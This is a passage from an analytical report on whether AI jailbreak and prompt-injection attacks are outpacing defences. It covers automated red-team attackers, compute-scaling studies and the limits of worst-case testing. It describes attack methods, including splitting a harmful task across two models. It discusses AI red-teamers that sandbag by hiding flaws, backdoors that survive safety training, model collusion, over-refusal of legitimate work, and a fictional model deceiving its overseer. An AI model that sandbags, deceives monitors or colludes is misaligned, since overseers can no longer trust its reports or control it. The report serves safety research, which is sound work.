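When a newer model resists a fixed set of attacks, the result mainly shows that old prompts no longer work. *GPT-Red* notes that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so testers need stronger attackers to find the remaining weaknesses.

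### A stronger attacker against the same targets

Gray Swan's work for Anthropic is also the clearest case of an attacker improving while the targets stay the same. The attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as the older version, again with 200 attempts per scenario. All the targets in the table had reasoning switched on.

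| Target | Older attacker, successful attempts | Newer attacker, successful attempts | Older attacker, scenarios broken | Newer attacker, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 7 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

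The older attacker usually needed many attempts to break Opus 5. The newer one, with a success rate of 90.93%, would usually need only one, so limiting attempts would no longer protect the model much. Opus 5 also looked more robust than either Fable model against the older attacker, but less robust than both against the newer one. A customer who relied on the older attacker's scores could therefore have chosen a model that was less robust against the newer attacker.

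Anthropic regards the test as highly permissive towards the attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real adversary rarely knows exactly how a company has set up its agent. The rates are therefore too high to use as estimates of ordinary risk. But both versions of Shade had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the increase between them.

The passing of requests to Opus 4.8 again complicates the Fable rows. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through it, which implies that attacks on those requests worked nearly nine times in ten. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier chose which requests went where and may have left Fable 5.1 with less effective attacks. Passing requests to an older model also means that a company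 can release a new product and still expose its customers to the older model's weaknesses. Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison because it passed no requests to another model in the older attacker's test, and the attack success rate against it rose about 65-fold.

Anthropic's probes cut the newer attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% against Opus 5 and from 56.87% to 12.80% against Fable 5.1. An attacker with 200 attempts could still break all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 36 of them on Fable 5.1.

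GPT-Red and UK AISI's automated attack also broke unchanged targets that had mostly resisted human attackers. These automated attackers improved through training and better design as well as through more capable underlying models. "Alignment regression", the idea that smarter models erode the safety of older ones, therefore describes only part of the threat to a system already in use.

### Attackers and targets of the same date

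A tester needs the best attacker available at each model's release to learn whether each new model is safer at its release than its predecessor was. Two Anthropic tests, seven months apart, come close to meeting this requirement, but their results conflict.

Attacks on models in coding became more successful between February and September 2026. In February, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, VentureBeat reports. By September, the newer version of Shade was succeeding in more than half its attempts on Fable 5.1 in coding.

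When the agent operated a computer through its screen, the trend was the opposite. A single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. Against Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios (14.3%) after 200 attempts on each. The 78.6% measured in February matches 11 out of 14, so the scenarios may well have been the same. But Gray Swan built its stronger attacker for coding, and the one it used for computer control may have been little better than the attacker from seven months earlier. The improvement on screen-based tasks may therefore belong with the results from tests where the attacker stayed the same.

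OpenAI has tested its models against attackers of roughly the same date. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in content that an agent reads succeeded 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time on the three versions of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and attacked the model with its latest automated attackers. That is the right kind of test for this question, although OpenAI builds both sides and its attackers may miss the same weaknesses that its defences do.

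A few days of outside testing and a developer's own automated system can lead to very different conclusions about the developer's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on known software flaws, but never got a working attack from that model alone. 10a Labs sent it more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be used as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked it for help with 200 harmful or potentially harmful matters and got useful information on two. But Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, later broke every combination of model and cyber task in the company's own test.

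The answer depends just as much on the measure. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so in its tests a skilled attacker could still eventually succeed against each new generation. But the work this took had increased about fortyfold in the institute's main comparison.

A developer could answer the question more directly by keeping its old models and attackers and retesting every combination at each release. Anthropic's September results are a partial version of this test, with two attackers and four targets. They no longer covered the newest models by November, when Anthropic released the next generation (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

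### How unevenly defences have spread

Nearly all the progress described so far comes from a few companies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports the results of a September 2026 test in which Scale AI gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. The worst performer, a leading open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two models stayed under 1%.

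People wrote all the prompts in advance as single messages, using 20 different tactics, so no automated attacker took part. A language model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The test had no way to revise a prompt after a refusal, so the low rates don't show how the best models would do against PAIR, let alone Anvil. It also compares models at only one date, so it can't show whether attack or defence is gaining. It does show that an adversary refused by one model can often get an answer from another without a sophisticated attack.

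Success rates for prompt injection show a similar spread. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from any other developer. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic published the comparison, and the conditions weren't identical. The Claude models had their standard blocking classifiers on, while the other companies' public versions may not have had comparable protection.

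Defences also vary by subject. The UK AI Security Institute found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, partly because companies build some classifiers for only one kind of misuse. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up still worked on some very recent systems.

General capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness. The institute found an R² of 0.097 when it compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. It attributes the rest of the variation mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A newer or more capable model is therefore not automatically safer, which supports the doubts about the part of Panfilov and colleagues' trend that concerns target models.

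### Why nobody can patch released weights

The owner of a closed model can respond to a new attack within weeks. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in "over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure is for one known technique, and an adversary could look for variations. But Anthropic could install the fix for every customer at once, because all requests go through its computers. It can also make its classifiers stricter, close accounts and pay outsiders to report new jailbreaks. In 2025, after government testers found a jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address that whole class of attack.

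A developer that releases a model's weights gives up these options. It can publish a safer version, but every existing copy keeps working, and a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to switch. That person can also train away the refusals and turn off any classifier that came with the model.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might offer more lasting protection, since a model can't output what it never learned. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in October 2026 that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo its effect.

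The situation is better for prompt injection, where the person running the model is usually the intended victim and so wants the defence to work. A company that uses an open model for its email assistant can install a newer version or add its own classifier. But it has to know about the problem and do the work itself, and many companies will be slow.

New open-weight models also put closed targets at greater risk. Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent on a closed model and changes nothing for a year, and in that time someone releases the weights of a far better attacker. The agent is as robust as before, but anyone can now download the attacker, remove its refusals, train it on attacks and run it. In the invented table, the agent has moved down its column. Its owner can still look for suspicious activity when the attacks arrive, but nobody can monitor the preparation.

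The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is roughly how long developers have to prepare. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute put this lag at four to eight months, based on outside estimates of general capability. If that still holds, in less than a year anyone will be able to run a model that attacks about as well as today's closed models. Specialised attackers could take longer to spread because OpenAI and Anthropic keep GPT-Red and Anvil private, or they could arrive sooner because the open model Kimi K2.6 already matches Claude Opus 4.6 at designing attack algorithms.

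An open model can help with misuse even if it can't jailbreak the target. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers got a working attack by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces and having a less capable model do the critical steps. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal, but they couldn't control what the second model did with the pieces. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as much without Fable 5.1's help.

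When Anthropic grades a jailbreak, it measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Getting a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have counted as severe before the flaw became public in 2021, but wouldn't now that every scanner detects it. By this standard, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less serious when open models catch up, even though the overall danger has increased.

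### The best case for each side

The argument that attack is outpacing defence rests on how quickly an attacker can improve. In the coding test, Gray Swan went from rarely breaking Opus 5 to nearly always breaking it without needing a new generation of language model. A defender has to find the weakness, build a fix that doesn't block too much legitimate work, and get it into every product that uses the model. Published robustness scores also usually come from tests against attackers the testers already have. If those scores collapse whenever a better attacker appears, weak testing partly explains the earlier claims of progress.

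The main objection is that the strongest attackers, Shade and Anvil, had a developer's cooperation, which criminals don't normally get. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence of what customers face.

Defence looks stronger when judged by the effort a real adversary needs rather than by whether any attack exists. Skilled people need far longer to jailbreak the best closed models than they did in 2024, and old attacks rarely work. Developers also get the most powerful automated attackers first. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running 1,000 of these chips for a month. It continues to attack the model after release, and fixes and retests the jailbreaks that people report. Few adversaries could match that effort before the developer has fixed many of the same weaknesses.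 The UK AI Security Institute argues that even imperfect safeguards can delay easy, widespread misuse long enough for society to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

The defender's advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps testing and updating, and part of it comes from refusing legitimate work. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, like Fable 5's, deliberately block some harmless requests. Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic says it also refuses more legitimate ones.

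The best-funded developers have probably increased the effort needed for a real attack on their current closed models faster than outsiders have found ways to reduce it. This judgement is least certain for coding agents, where the newest attacker did far better than its predecessor. The evidence clearly shows that attackers have the advantage against closed models that nobody updates, and a person who wants harmful help from an open-weight model doesn't even need an attack.

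## What the scaling results imply for far more capable attackers and targets

Predictions about attackers and targets that are both far more capable than today's models have to extrapolate trends beyond the range anyone has measured. A few studies help by varying how much computation the attacker uses, how much the developer puts into training, and how long the target reasons before it answers. Their results give some support to the hope that scale helps defence, but mainly for narrow tasks with clear rules.

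### Computation spent on attack and on defence

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when attacker and defender both use more compute. Most of the targets were classifiers, because a classifier's mistakes are easy to count and even tiny models can do simple tasks. The six tasks were detecting spam, rating film reviews as positive or negative, checking whether two passwords match, comparing the lengths of two words, and judging answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The models came from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The main attack was GCG, which adds a string of characters to the input.

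Larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Extra computation helped attackers steadily. The researchers modelled this as

ρ / (1 − ρ) ∝ κ^a,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a depends on the model and task. If a were 0.5, an attacker who spent 100 times as much would multiply the odds of success by ten, for instance from a 1% success rate to about 9%.

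The defence was adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more total computation.

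Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. Every model had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only ten times as much. For a model of a given size, the attacker therefore gains more than the defender from the same proportional increase in compute.

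Larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This projection is less certain than the slopes. Adversarial training helped large and small models about equally, so the larger models' advantage came from being already more robust before it, and that initial difference was much clearer in Pythia than in the newer Qwen2.5.

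*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, October 2026) reanalysed the Pythia data to calculate how much defence computation was needed to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10%. The requirement grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% confidence interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence computation. Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N in this family, so the defence requirement fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The computation for a GCG attack with a fixed number of steps also grows roughly in proportion to N, so at that attack length the attacker's computation rose faster than the defender's.

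The smaller models in this data trained for more rounds than the larger ones, which probably makes the exponent look too low. The four smallest models trained in the same way, but with so few sizes the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The result also depends on the training method, since none of the models reached the 10% target against GCG when they trained on random strings instead of GCG attacks.

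Howe and colleagues found a similar limit when they moved the attack string. Sufficiently large models trained against strings at the end of the input stayed fairly robust when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted the same kind of string at the start.

### Cheap attacks on larger chatbots

Results from classifiers are only a rough guide to chatbots, because an attacker can also persuade a chatbot. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared how much computation three attacks needed against chatbots from the Qwen2.5 family, using 200 HarmBench requests and up to ten steps per request. It measured the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half the requests. One of the three, the template attack, wraps each request in ready-made disguises.

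| Attack | Cost, 0.5B target | Cost, 7B target | Requests broken, 0.5B | Requests broken, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Only GCG came to need much more computation. Most of the twentyfold increase is due to model size, because the 7-billion-parameter model is 14 times the size of the smallest one and each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation. PAIR and the templates still succeeded in nearly every case. An adversary will choose the attack that works with the least computation, so a defence that increases the computation needed for one attack gives little protection if others still need little.

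### Longer reasoning by the target

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks.

The clearest gains came on tasks with unambiguous rules. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to make it give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed attack strength, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model used a web page containing planted instructions to answer questions.

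Longer reasoning by the target model helped little against an AI attacker that could rephrase harmful requests up to 25 times, because the attacker needed only a few tries at every level of reasoning. It typically removed the sign of bad intent, leaving a question that OpenAI's rules allowed the model to answer, but the judge still counted the answer as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch between the judge and the rules rather than to a failure of robustness. That is a fair reading of the test, but a real adversary can exploit the same mismatch if the permitted answer is useful.

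Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it would reason. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, which is a real but modest increase in difficulty for a determined attacker.

Reasoning also gave attackers a new target. One attack prompted the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. At most levels of reasoning, attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

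Later work mostly confirms this pattern. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), the share of planted instructions that Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. If the attacker could read the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because it had more chances to contain something the attacker wanted.

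*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that extra computation mainly helps models that are already fairly robust. In tests with altered images, a written instruction to resist the attack helped a model with extensive adversarial training, but not an ordinary one. If this holds more widely, reasoning can supplement safety training but not replace it.

Two studies looked at harmful requests that are harder to recognise. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a model had to infer the harmful intent from scattered information. With a 64,000-token context, it responded safely 12% of the time at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. *RAPO* (2026) found that as attacks became more complex, a small Qwen3 model devoted a smaller share of its reasoning to safety. Longer reasoning therefore helps only if the model uses it to consider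 whether the request is safe.

### Reasons to expect defence to win

More capable models should get better at recognising the intent behind a user's request or a planted instruction. This should help most against prompt injection, where the target only has to work out whose instructions to follow. It helps less with misuse, because an attacker can leave their intent out of the request. A toxicologist, a novelist and a poisoner can all send the same question, and even a very capable model can't tell from the question alone which of them sent it. Refusing all three would penalise the legitimate users, and checking the user's history can miss an attacker who spreads a project over several accounts or models.

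Developers also get the strongest attacker first, and can train a new model against it before outsiders have anything comparable. This advantage depends on outsiders needing a model of similar ability. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as an attacker. In conversations of several messages, it succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1, a much more capable OpenAI model, up from 37% before the training. A 14-billion-parameter model modified only to remove its refusals reached 55%. The capability-gap curve could therefore badly underestimate what a small model trained to attack can do. However, GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer targets may be harder to attack.

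Large developers have far more computation than almost any adversary, and Canale's result suggests that defending larger models could take a shrinking share of it. But a developer has to protect every request, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 are attacks. If the developer doubles the reasoning on every request, it pays for 100,000 longer answers per attack. It can save money by reserving long reasoning for suspicious requests, but attackers can then avoid that scrutiny by making their requests look ordinary.

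*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about how AI could go badly wrong, describes a fictional company that releases a very capable model in July 2027. The model would be dangerous if terrorists got hold of its weights, but it is "extremely robust to jailbreaks" while it runs on the company's servers. Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario as a prediction of systems that are impossible to jailbreak, and note that it offers no empirical evidence for this. "Extremely robust" is a weaker claim than "impossible to jailbreak", and it applies only to a model whose weights the company controls.

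The best-defended closed models are becoming harder to jailbreak, but Anvil could still break Anthropic's models in late 2026. Developers would have to improve their defenses a great deal to make jailbreaks impractical for well-equipped attackers by mid-2027, and the scaling studies don't show that greater general capability alone would be enough.

### Reasons to expect attack to win

An attacker needs only one of its attempts to succeed, and that success may be worth more when the target is more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models keep most of their ability when jailbroken, although they lose more on tasks that need more reasoning. A weak attacker that succeeds once by chance can therefore get help far beyond its own abilities.

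The value of one success depends on the task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 requests, and the safeguards block half of all requests at random. If a blocked user can rephrase and try again, the attack takes about 40 requests on average. If the first block closes the account, only about one account in a million gets through all 20. Detecting and removing attackers can therefore matter more than the success rate of each attempt. A real company can't close accounts this readily, because its classifiers also block innocent users.

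The attacker also gets to study a finished defence before choosing an attack, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a defender who spreads a fixed capacity c over S combinations of attack skills, so each combination gets only c/S. Fifty techniques form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so the capacity for each combination shrinks quickly as attackers combine more techniques.

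This argument is too pessimistic if training against some combinations also protects against others. Howe and colleagues found that it can to a limited extent, since large models resisted attacks that put the string in a slightly different place. The developer of a closed model can also respond after each attack, but once a company has released a model's weights, it can't fix the copies attackers already have.

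Cheap AI agents can search for attacks continuously, but it's unclear how much the extra time helps. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that deeper searches bring diminishing returns. In its TAP attacks on Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes came in the first round, and few new ones appeared by the third.

*GPT-Red* reports better results for attackers that keep trying. In its tests, an internal model without refusals attacked a GPT-5-series model, and success kept rising with the number of queries. An agent that could learn from each reply did better than one making the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with more queries. The studies used different attackers and kinds of attack, so they don't directly conflict. Their results probably differ because a fixed procedure such as TAP soon stops producing new approaches, whereas an agent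 that learns from its failures keeps producing them for longer. If so, more capable agents would gain more from long searches, and early stopping in today's tests would make them a poor guide to what future attackers will find.

### Why a low average doesn't establish worst-case safety

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 different attack prompts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, by the usual 95% confidence limit. If the rate is one in a million, the test had a 99% chance of finding no successful attack, and attackers who together send ten million similar prompts would succeed about ten times.

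Two models can also have the same average failure rate but very different worst cases. Suppose Model A has a one-in-a-million chance of complying with an attack prompt, whichever prompt is used, while Model B always complies with one particular prompt in every million and refuses the rest. Both fail once in a million attempts on average. An attacker can't do much better than that against Model A, but anyone who finds a working prompt for Model B can post it online, and it will work every time for everyone. A tester choosing prompts at random would need to try about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one that works on Model B.

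In symbols, if prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the average over n prompts is (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, while the worst case is the largest pᵢ. For an attacker who tries each prompt once, the earlier formula for at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They estimated each prompt's probability of working, even when it was tiny, rather than recording only whether the prompt worked. They then studied how the largest probabilities grew as they sampled more prompts. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure.

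This helps estimate how often ordinary use or a fixed set of attacks will produce a rare failure. But it assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker looks for prompts that don't. Such an attacker might find Model B's weak prompt in a few hundred attempts if the model's replies give any hint that the attacker is getting closer. More testing can make undiscovered failures less likely, but it can't prove a worst-case limit for untested inputs.

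### Whether people could trust a red-teamer more capable than themselves

If future targets are too capable for people to test well, developers will rely on AI red-teamers that are also more capable than people. When such a red-teamer reports a successful attack, people can usually check it by running the attack again. They have nothing to rerun if it reports finding no attacks, which could mean that the target is safe or that the red-teamer missed something.

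Canale describes how weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. Let C be the number of known failures that a developer has corrected, U the number still hidden, and p the share of hidden failures that an audit finds. The model's true score is C/(C + U), but the audit's estimate is C/(C + pU). With 90 corrected failures and ten hidden ones, the true score is 90%. An auditor that finds half the hidden failures reports 94.7%, and one that finds only a tenth of them reports 98.9%. If targets improve faster than red-teamers, p may fall from one generation to the next, which would make the reported trend look better than the real one.

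A capable red-teamer might underperform for several reasons. Its own safety training could make it hold back, as it did with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers can fix this by removing refusals from an internal model. Its training could also have rewarded only some kinds of attack. Most worryingly, it might hide weaknesses on purpose, for example because it has learned goals of its own and reporting a flaw would lead the developer to retrain a similar model. Removing refusals wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

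Developers can test for underperformance by planting weaknesses and checking how many the red-teamer finds, which gives an estimate of p. They can also compare its findings with those of people and weaker models, since a serious flaw that a weaker tester finds and the red-teamer misses suggests underperformance. But planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, and a red-teamer that is hiding flaws might recognise the test and report only the planted ones.

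In Canale's experiments with Qwen2.5 models, 128 to 256 training examples removed a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) when the defender knew the trigger. When the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training in four of the five model sizes.

A red-teamer may also share the target's blind spots. GPT-Red and Anvil both attack models closely related to their own. If attacker and target both learned to treat some kind of dangerous answer as harmless, the attacker may not try to elicit it, and a judge from the same family may not flag it. Suppose two red-teamers each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%, but if they have the same blind spots, they still miss 10%. A second attacker from another developer is therefore more useful than another copy of the first, and human testers remain useful for the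 same reason.

Someone has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and people may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar chemical procedure would work. As targets surpass human experts, developers may need AI judges as well as AI attackers, and would then have to trust both. They can reasonably use a very capable AI attacker to find flaws, but its failure to find any should be treated as weak evidence that there are none, unless independent tests show that it would have found them.

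### Misuse by people and attacks by AI systems on their own initiative

In all these experiments, people gave the attacker its goal. The results therefore measure how well models can attack, and provide almost no evidence about how often a model would decide to attack on its own. This hardly matters for misuse by people, because the person supplies the motive.

Several conclusions would hold whether a person or an AI system started the attack, because they depend on the messages and the target's response to them. More capable and better-trained attackers succeed more often, repeated attempts raise the chance of success, a target that nobody updates becomes easier to break, and a low average success rate can hide an attack that works reliably. For attacks that an AI system starts for its own ends, the evidence on prompt injection is probably more relevant than the evidence on harmful requests,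 because such a system would more likely want another agent to use its tools or permissions than to explain how to make a weapon.

Other conclusions assume that the attacker is a person outside the company. Human red-teamers are forecast to become less effective, but that is no reason to expect the same of AI attackers, whose ability can rise with the target's. Closed models can hinder a human adversary by refusing to help, but a model that attacks on its own initiative has already departed from its safety training. The developer's head start could become a risk, since the most capable attacker might be the developer's own unreleased model, running inside the company with access to its computers and possibly to the target's weights.

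An AI system might also get another's help without breaking the other's safety training. Two copies of a model with the same unwanted goal could cooperate openly, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't reveal this. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company's model called Agent-4 has goals its developers didn't intend. An earlier, less capable model oversees Agent-4 but struggles to follow what it is doing, and Agent-4 knows how to look good to this overseer. Agent-4 gains influence by keeping the company's trust, so the overseer's resistance to jailbreaks doesn't stop it.

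A developer has more control over an AI attacker inside its own systems than over a criminal with an open-weight model. The attacker has to run on the developer's computers and use its networks, so the developer can record the preparation as well as the attack, limit which agents can communicate, and shut the system down. Whether it notices the attack in time to stop it depends partly on its monitors, which may be AI models that the attacker can also try to mislead.
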